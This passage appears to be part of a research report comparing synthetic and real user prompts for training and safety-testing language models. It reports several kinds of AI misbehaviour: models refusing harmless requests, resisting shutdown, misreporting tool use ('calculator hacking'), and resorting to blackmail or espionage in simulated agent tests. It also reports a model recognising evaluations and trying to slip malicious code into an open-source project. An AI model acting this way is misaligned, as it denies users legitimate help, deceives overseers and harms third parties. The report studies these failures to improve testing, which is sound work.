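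Khoo and colleagues report examples but no rates. The logs had no student identifiers, so one persistent student could have written many of the prompts. The paper's test set has 299 handwritten prompts, with about 50 in each of six categories. It can show whether a synthetic set covers children's questions, but not how common each kind of question should be.

### Harms that logs cannot show

Some harms are too rare to measure. If an auditor reads *n* random messages and finds no example of a harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 messages, this upper limit is 0.03%, three times OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. A request that occurs once in a million messages would appear two or three times in the entire first WildChat release.

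Counts of the rarest categories are uncertain even in a large log. In *sharetrawl*, the labelling model found 326 conversations involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm and 483 involving cyber harm, after a cheaper model had screened out most conversations. The maintainers had the stronger labelling model check 2,000 of the screened-out conversations, and it flagged one. They estimate that the screen missed about 76 conversations across all categories, but the check is consistent with as many as 429, which is more than the 326 found for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

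People conceal other harms. An offender can split a project into innocent-looking questions, use several accounts, or run a downloadable model that sends nothing to a provider. People in distress may also say less on a site that publishes conversations, and a larger sample of the same log would still lack anything its users never typed.

Maintainers also remove the most serious material before release. WildChat's maintainers deleted 1.3% of the conversations collected for its later release to remove sexual content involving minors. *Sharetrawl*'s maintainers also screen out child-safety material, and they withhold any conversation that the screening model refuses to judge, so other severe content may be lost too. These removals are necessary, but a count of zero in the public files is therefore no evidence that users never make such requests.

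Hand-built tests can cover some of what logs lack, although they have gaps too. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* added 30 handwritten prompts because the benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT did not cover two standard categories, privacy and suicide and self-harm. Some existing prompts do mention suicide (Golchin and Wetter list "commit suicide" among the stock phrases), so a keyword search would have missed this gap. For harms like these, an auditor can ask specialists whether the synthetic set covers the right situations, but cannot learn from any public log how often each one should appear.

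## What the mismatch does to the model that is trained

Differences between synthetic and real instructions do not automatically make a model worse. In what statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of requests differs between training and use, but the right response to each request stays the same. Training averages over instructions, and the best response to one instruction does not depend on how often the others occur, so a model with enough capacity and training could learn the best response to every request in the training set. Changing the mix of those requests would then do no harm.

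Real models make mistakes, and the mix determines how much the mistakes matter. Let $f(c)$ be the share of requests of type *c* that a model handles badly, and let $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ again be the shares of that type in real use and in the synthetic set. The failure rate in real use is

$$\sum_c P(c)f(c) = \sum_c \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}\,Q(c)f(c) \;\le\; \max_c \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \times \sum_c Q(c)f(c)$$

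The last sum is the failure rate on the synthetic set. In the earlier example with three types of request, personal advice has the largest ratio, 3, because it makes up 60% of real requests and 20% of synthetic ones. A model that fails on 2% of the synthetic set can therefore fail on at most 6% of real requests. Leaving out a type of request is much more dangerous than making it rare. If the generator writes no advice requests, the ratio is infinite, and the model could handle every synthetic instruction perfectly and still fail on every advice request, which is 60% of real use.

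This limit assumes that the model fails equally often on real and synthetic requests of the same type. That assumption does not hold if the model's behaviour depends on surface features of the training prompts. If every training request for code uses formal language and no other request does, the rules "write code when the user wants code" and "write code when the language is formal" fit the data equally well. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when someone asks for code casually or asks for something else formally.

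The right response to an instruction can also depend on who is asking. A generator that always read 03/04/2025 as 3 April would teach the model the wrong default for American users, even if its mix of tasks matched real use perfectly.

Researchers use the term "alignment generalization" for whether a model keeps the intended behaviour it learned on training instructions when it is given other kinds of instructions. Few experiments test this by changing only where the prompts come from.

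### The same model trained on chat-log and synthetic prompts

The most direct comparison is in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper that trained the same 8B Llama 3 model with DPO on two sets of prompts. One set came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the other from a synthetic pipeline similar to UltraChat's. For both sets, the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt and a large reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a random one became the alternative.

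The same reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,024 unused LMSYS prompts and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The win rate is how often the trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three training runs.

| Training prompts | LMSYS win rate | LMSYS reward | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
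| None (starting model) | 50% | 5.284 | 50% | 5.383 |
| LMSYS | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 5.600 ± 0.006 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 73.3% ± 1.1 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

The LMSYS prompts did better on LMSYS, and the synthetic prompts did slightly better on AlpacaEval. The intervals overlap for reward on LMSYS and for win rate on AlpacaEval, so each lead is clear on only one of the two measures. The synthetic prompts produced 93% of the LMSYS prompts' increase in reward on LMSYS, and the LMSYS prompts produced 86% of the synthetic prompts' increase on AlpacaEval.

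This result supports matching the training prompts to the requests a model will receive, but it does not show that real prompts are better in general. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the prompts' source, because the same model wrote the responses and the same judge scored them. However, Sun and colleagues do not report how many synthetic prompts they used, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The design also favours the LMSYS prompts on the LMSYS test, because the starting model had already been trained on 100,000 other LMSYS prompts and the researchers chose their training settings based on results from another LMSYS sample.

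Other choices in the same setup had larger effects. With a related training method, generating fresh responses during training instead of using a fixed set raised the LMSYS win rate from 70.2% to 78.6%. When Sun and colleagues then replaced the original judge with a reward model learned from the preference data, the win rate fell to 57.3%. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from a better reward model than from more realistic prompts, at least for ordinary chat.

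### When only the responses change

Synthetic datasets usually contain synthetic responses as well as synthetic prompts, so comparing whole datasets can confuse the effects of the two. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) kept the real prompts and varied the responses. They had more than 50 open models answer the user messages in over a million WildChat conversations. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on 250,000 conversations, each time with responses from a different model.

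| Model that wrote the responses | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU Pro (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 0.30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ | 13.4 | 6.05 | 0.32 |

The AlpacaEval score varied by almost 28 points with the prompts unchanged. Scores on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed. Style may explain part of the difference in chat scores. The fine-tuned models closely copied their teachers' use of bold text and headings, and AlpacaEval and MT-Bench both use a model as judge. Feuer and Hegde think the judge rewarded comprehensive, clearly structured responses.

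These results make some earlier evidence in favor of real prompts harder to interpret. In the *Olmo 3* trial, the WildChat data that raised the AlpacaEval score by about 13 points added new responses as well as new prompts, and responses alone can have an effect of this size.

The same problem affects Feuer and Hegde's own best result. They combined about 247,000 WildChat conversations, answered by Qwen2.5-72B, with about 100,000 exam-style questions and 20,000 synthetic algebra problems. A model trained on this mix had a higher average score across nine benchmarks than models trained on Tülu 3's much larger mix, on Magpie or on UltraChat. But the mixes also differ in their responses, size and share of exam questions, so the result doesn't establish that real prompts are better than synthetic ones.

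Real prompts do not make up for weak responses. When Feuer and Hegde trained on WildChat's original responses, which came mostly from GPT-3.5, adding more conversations soon stopped helping. With responses from three other models, scores kept rising up to 500,000 conversations, the largest amount tested.

### Training an assistant with a simulated user

In a conversation, the user's reactions determine what the assistant has to deal with next, so an unrealistic user can distort every later turn. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning with four different simulated users, all based on the same 14B model:

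- The first was told to act as a user with a given goal.
- The second opened with a real WildChat user's first message, and the model improvised the rest.
- The third also received a random description of how to behave, such as "be impatient".
- The fourth was a trained user model, fine-tuned on the user turns of WildChat.

Each conversation ran for at most five user messages. The assistant saw only the messages, while the two judge models that then scored the conversation could also see the user's goal.

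The researchers tested the results on WildBench, which contains 1,024 WildChat conversations held out of the public release. An assistant writes the last response in each conversation, and a judge checks it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the initial assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 51.1% |
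| Told to act as a user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Behaviour descriptions | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Using a real first message was enough to produce over a third of the difference between the simplest simulator and the trained one. That part of the experiment is closest to an ordinary instruction set, where most entries are first messages. The rest of the difference came from what the user does later.

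WildBench gives the trained user model an advantage because the benchmark's conversations and the user model's training data both come from WildChat. The study's test with people does not have this problem. In that test, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns, comparing two assistants' responses side by side at every turn.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
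|---|---|---|
| Simplest simulator against initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained user model against initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained user model against simplest simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People could detect no improvement in the assistant trained with the simplest simulator, although its score with that simulator rose during training from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, about as much as the other assistants gained with theirs. When the trained user model played the user, this assistant scored only 72.9, up from 60.9 before training. The assistant trained with that user model scored 82.5 in the same test, and it did at least as well as the others with the three simulators it hadn't been trained with.

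Making the role-playing model larger did not help significantly. The WildBench win rate against the initial assistant was 61.3% with the original version and 63.3% with a newer 32B model and behaviour descriptions. For the trained user model, moving from 14B to 32B raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A larger model seems to imitate users better only if it has learned from real users.

In creative writing, role-play and editing, the assistant trained with the WildChat user model met more requirements than the one trained with the simplest simulator, by 12.9, 11.8 and 10.2 percentage points respectively. In maths and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those tasks depends mostly on problem-solving ability, which the training did little to change.

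The experiment isolates the simulator's effect well, because the goals, judges and starting assistant were the same in every run. However, it cannot show which feature of the simulated user made the difference. The trained user model was also harder to assist, since the initial assistant scored 60.9 with it and 68.5 with the simplest simulator. Practice with difficult users might therefore explain some of the benefit, but probably not all of it, because the simulator with behaviour descriptions was almost as hard (63.1) and produced a weaker assistant.

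The effect is larger than the one Sun and colleagues found, though the two studies use different models, judges and methods. One plausible reason is that errors accumulate over a conversation. In simulations with the trained user model, the assistant trained with it increased its lead as conversations got longer.

### Behaviour tied to the wording of prompts

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of the second danger in the argument above, behaviour that depends on surface features. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If one dataset has its own style of prompt, a model can learn to treat that style as a signal for the behaviour.

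The researchers mainly studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. To trace a fault to its source, they had a model list ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the fine-tuning data. For a faulty response, they found the 1,000 most similar response features in the data and counted the prompt features that occurred with them.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. In 831 of the 1,000 matches, the training prompt used highly formal vocabulary. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those occurrences are in codealpaca, a coding dataset with model-written instructions. During training, then, the word was a good sign that the user wanted code. Few English WildChat conversations open with a coding request, so the word would be a poor sign there unless people requesting code used it much more often than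 other users.

Two further tests changed only the style of a question and measured the cost:

- **Mathematical notation.** In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 cannot actually run. Adding LaTeX to other maths questions made the model use the package 50% more often and invent its output, which lowered accuracy. The habit survived later reinforcement learning on maths.
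- **Layout.** The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which call for short answers. The model's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed.

These tests show that wording alone can change a model's behaviour. Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data to show that particular training examples cause such effects. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 prompts that ask when someone invented something they did not invent, each with a response that corrects the mistake. The trained model also denied true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those prompts reduced these false denials, and so did adding similar questions about true inventions. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

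A very small part of the data can therefore have a visible effect. The 250 prompts are less than 0.03% of the roughly 940,000 in Tülu 3's fine-tuning set. Removing them would hardly change any of the usual measures of distance between the set and a chat log, so those measures would not reveal them.

None of these experiments compares real with synthetic prompts, and human-written datasets can also have a peculiar style. Synthetic datasets seem more likely to have one, though, because a single generating prompt can give thousands of instructions the same phrasing. Real users phrase the same need in many ways, which makes it harder for a model to rely on any one phrasing.

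### Side effects that an audit of prompts would miss

Training data can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small datasets that look ordinary but have an unexpected effect. They found 6,575 that increased one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Most of these datasets had about 150 prompts and responses. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

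Human experts could rarely predict the effects. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read the data named a behaviour that it induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effects often carried over to other models, and 72% of the datasets affected all five other models tested.

These results bear only indirectly on synthetic instructions. All the datasets are at least partly synthetic, but Ye and colleagues built them to have side effects and did not compare them with sets of real prompts. Some of the methods kept existing prompts and changed only the responses, so the prompts may not have caused the side effects. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. Still, the results suggest that training data can be harmful even when its prompts match real use in every measurable way. In practice, a dataset meant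 to teach business skills turned out to have made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

### Refusing harmless requests

Synthetic safety data could plausibly cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses acceptable requests. Prompts written to represent a category of harm tend to name the harm openly, so a model may learn to react to the words. One precaution is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as in the WildJailbreak dataset (2024).

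Models released in late 2025 refused some requests for seemingly superficial reasons. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming task, apparently because the function names mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust. The researchers found these cases with a program that repeatedly generates prompts and keeps the ones that produce the worst failures. After the search, all 75 prompts collected for Sonnet 4.5 led to an unwarranted refusal, compared with 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily a search can find such failures, but not how often users encounter them. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't trace the refusals to synthetic prompts.

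Better evidence on frequency comes from a safety system that Anthropic trained largely on synthetic data and then ran on real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, a set of guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training then wrote requests and responses for each kind, and other models paraphrased and translated them and produced new attacks. The researchers added harmless examples from contractors, but no conversations from Anthropic's users.

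| Version | What it blocks | Result on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Weapons in all four categories | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 2025, improved | Weapons in all four categories | About 1.74% wrongly refused |
| 2025, improved | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| 2026 successor | Weapons in all four categories | 0.05% flagged |

The prototype would have been unusable because it refused so many requests, partly due to the synthetic prompts and partly because its developers had deliberately favoured security over convenience. People hired to break it spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a method that made it answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Training on synthetic attacks therefore helped it resist human attackers, although resisting attacks is easier for a system that refuses so much.

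The improved version still learned from synthetic data. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless content, added more kinds of paraphrase, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller base model. Because they made these changes together, the fall from 44% to 1.74% cannot be attributed to any one of them. The result does show that a system trained on synthetic prompts need not refuse a large share of real requests.

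Real requests contributed to the result because Sharma and colleagues used them to set the thresholds. A guard model scores each message, and the system blocks messages that score above the threshold. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers looked for thresholds that blocked the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, the guard could raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the rate by 0.38 points, or about 19 conversations.

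In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 work, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) again trained guards on synthetic data. They set the thresholds of their earlier designs to refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial where it ran alongside the real product. Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the guards work, for example by judging each response together with the request, so the improvement over 2025 is not evidence about the prompts.

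A threshold controls the number of false alarms but not which users receive them. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic in general. Suppose 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell there. An overall increase of 0.38 percentage points would then mean refusing 38% of harmless chemistry conversations. The real figure is probably much lower, but the example shows why an auditor should measure over-refusal separately for the topics closest to the forbidden ones.

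The low refusal rates show that synthetic training can work well when the thresholds are set using real conversations. Neither study trained a guard on real requests for comparison, so they don't establish whether real training prompts would have worked better. The result may not carry over to the assistant itself, which has no single threshold that a developer can adjust after training.

### From chat to agents

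A model can also be used in settings that its safety training didn't cover. In earlier simulated tests of agents, leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic considers three explanations for this behaviour in Claude. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other parts of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left gaps where the model fell back on what it learned in pre-training.

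Anthropic now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. This data had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for the agentic tests.

This is the clearest example of the first danger, because the safety training included almost no requests of this type. However, the case does not isolate the effect of who wrote the prompts. Chat written entirely by real users would have left the same gap, and an agent's work differs from chat in its length, tools and stakes. The tests were also simulated, so they do not show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

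Later results suggest that a developer can close one gap and leave others open. In a follow-up on the same blog, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but also concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. The researchers deliberately looked for these failures across many invented settings where failures might cause harm. Any search that broad would probably find some, so the findings are better evidence of where gaps remain than of how large they are.

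## What the mismatch does to safety tests

Safety tests often report how frequently a model fails, and that figure depends on the mix of requests in the test as well as on the model. To see how much, suppose the model in the earlier example with three types of request responds unacceptably to 1% of personal advice requests, 4% of editing requests and 10% of maths problems.

| Type | Failure rate | Share of real use | Adds to real rate | Share of synthetic test | Adds to test result |
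|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Editing | 4% | 0.3 | 1.2% | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Maths problems | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 5.0% |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2.8% | 1.0 | 6.4% |

The test result is more than twice the real failure rate, although the model is the same. A test can also understate the real rate. If the failure rates for advice and maths were swapped, the test would give 3.7% when the real rate was 7.3%.

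### Correcting the mix afterwards

An auditor who knows how common each type is in real use can correct the result without running a new test. Each test request gets a weight equal to its type's real share divided by its share of the test:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_i)}{Q(c_i)}\, z_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the type of request *i*, and $z_i$ is 1 if the model failed on it and 0 otherwise. In a test of 1,000 requests, the model would fail on about 2 of the 200 advice requests, 12 of the 300 editing requests and 50 of the 500 maths problems. The weights are 3, 1 and 0.2, so the weighted failures are 6, 12 and 10. They add up to 28 in 1,000, which is the real rate of 2.8%.

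The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few results have large weights. One more failure on an advice request would raise the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. The 1,000 weighted requests give about as much precision as 470 requests drawn from real use, by a standard approximation (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

Reweighting cannot help with a type of request that the test leaves out, because there are no results to weight. If the test had no advice requests, the auditor would know only that editing and maths add 2.2 percentage points to the real failure rate. Advice makes up 60% of real use, so that rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 62.2%.

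This correction, like the earlier limit on failures in real use, assumes that synthetic and real requests of the same type have equal failure rates. This is doubtful if the synthetic requests include details that real users leave out.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with its own chat log can test a new model on real messages instead. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations with a model it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

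1. **Sample.** Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Search for new problems.** Run an automated audit over the responses to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
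4. **Count.** Have a grading model label each response for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. **Check.** After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The forecast covers one response per conversation, so it misses how users would react to the new model. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

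The researchers applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, covering both forbidden content and misaligned actions such as lying about a tool's results. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

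The researchers fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", tests whose results OpenAI reports when it releases a model. They checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in nine kinds of forbidden content from one model to the next. For changes of at least 1.5-fold, the replays were right 92% of the time and the Challenging Prompts 54%.

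These percentages represent 12 and 7 of only 13 cases. In five cases the replays were right and the Challenging Prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five concern extremism. No model had failed on any of the Challenging Prompts for that topic, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replays were right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

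The Challenging Prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This comparison therefore shows that real prompts can also give misleading rates if developers select them for difficulty. It does not show that synthetic prompts give bad forecasts. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 in seven of the nine categories. The last two columns give failures per 100,000 responses across all traffic, whatever the user asked about.

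| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from replays | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The Challenging Prompts misrepresent which failures are most common, as well as how common they are. Graphic violence has the second-highest failure rate on these prompts but is one of the rarer failures in real use, where sexual content is the most common. GPT-5.4 still helped with non-violent crime in real use, where the failure rate fell only from GPT-5.2's 13.2 per 100,000 to 11.4. On the Challenging Prompts, the rate fell from 7.7% to zero.

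OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its current set of difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. These prompts can still expose weaknesses that a random sample would rarely reveal.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the replay forecasts. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's worked about as well. The replays were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. Forecasts matter most in those categories, but a developer cannot know before release which ones they will be.

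Unlike last month's rates, the replays can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues say the automated audit would have found this before release, but they established that only afterwards and for one fairly common behaviour.

### Where the largest errors came from

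Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

Such an error could arise because users changed what they asked or because the replay differed from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. These prompts came from the right period, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay environment. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's responses to openings from GPT-5.2's deployment, using the same environment so that only the prompts differed.

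The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated responses differently from the live product. They have since corrected this fault. Prompts from the previous model's users, a few months old at most, were a good enough substitute for current ones.

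Realistic instructions are therefore not enough for a realistic test, especially when the model uses tools. An agent may read files, run programs and send network requests, and the results affect what it does next. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has another model invent the tools' responses instead. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

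OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To find rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias, which is the same idea as the reweighting above. This would not reveal a failure that none of the old conversations can trigger, such as one that depends on a new tool.

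### When a model recognises the test

Synthetic tests have a further problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Reweighting cannot fix this, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is even if the test has the right mix of requests.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others might grade or oversee it.

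| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replayed conversations were close to real ones. The detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

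The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms on real traffic tended to involve people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The conventional tests also included human-written problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The near-perfect detection rate therefore reflects how the tests look, and only partly who wrote them. A synthetic set of ordinary-looking chat messages might be much harder to recognise, but this study did not include one.

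The detector's results also do not show that the model noticed the test while responding, or that it changed its behaviour. The two measures based on the model's reasoning come closer to showing this, but they count only the suspicions it writes down.

Replay does not entirely remove the problem for newer models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with it and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several different models had produced the original traffic, so some of the gap may come from differences between models rather than from replay. The simulated tools were slightly less convincing than in the earlier study, and a judge picked Astra's replayed run over the original in 42.6% of pairs.

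Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated suspicion still might, because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter than Sol's and to reveal less.

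Awareness was much more common in purpose-built tests. The evaluation group Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because awareness was so common and testing lasted only a few days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of what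 it would do in the real world. The institute does not yet know whether Astra limits its attacks in this way, and models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside auditors can replay public conversations but not OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

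That is better than you would expect given WildChat's age and unusual users. A 2.44-fold error is small enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but too large for most comparisons between similar models. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

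Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though people wrote them before the behaviour existed. But individual forecasts could be far off, and the range that covers 95% of them extends to errors of about 11-fold.

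Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate in six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold. Still, the weaker forecasts are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and WildChat's users had no agent to hand long tasks to.

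Auditors outside OpenAI also cannot see its models' full reasoning, which the graders used to judge misalignment. Hiding that reasoning from the graders raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Detection of concealed uncertainty suffered most, since it is hard to recognise without the reasoning. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations were with older OpenAI models. Nobody has published the same check against another company's traffic.

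### When a synthetic test still ranks models correctly

The best evidence for synthetic tests comes from the same article. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, uses models to generate long test conversations aimed at serious failures such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll compared published Petri scores with their own ranking, based on how 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour, without a list of categories.

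A fully synthetic test for severe failures ranked models in almost the same order as a test built on ordinary, rather old chat. For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them:

- Models may have a general tendency to behave well or badly that shows in everyday chat and also in high-stakes situations. WildChat would then be informative about dangers that it hardly contains.
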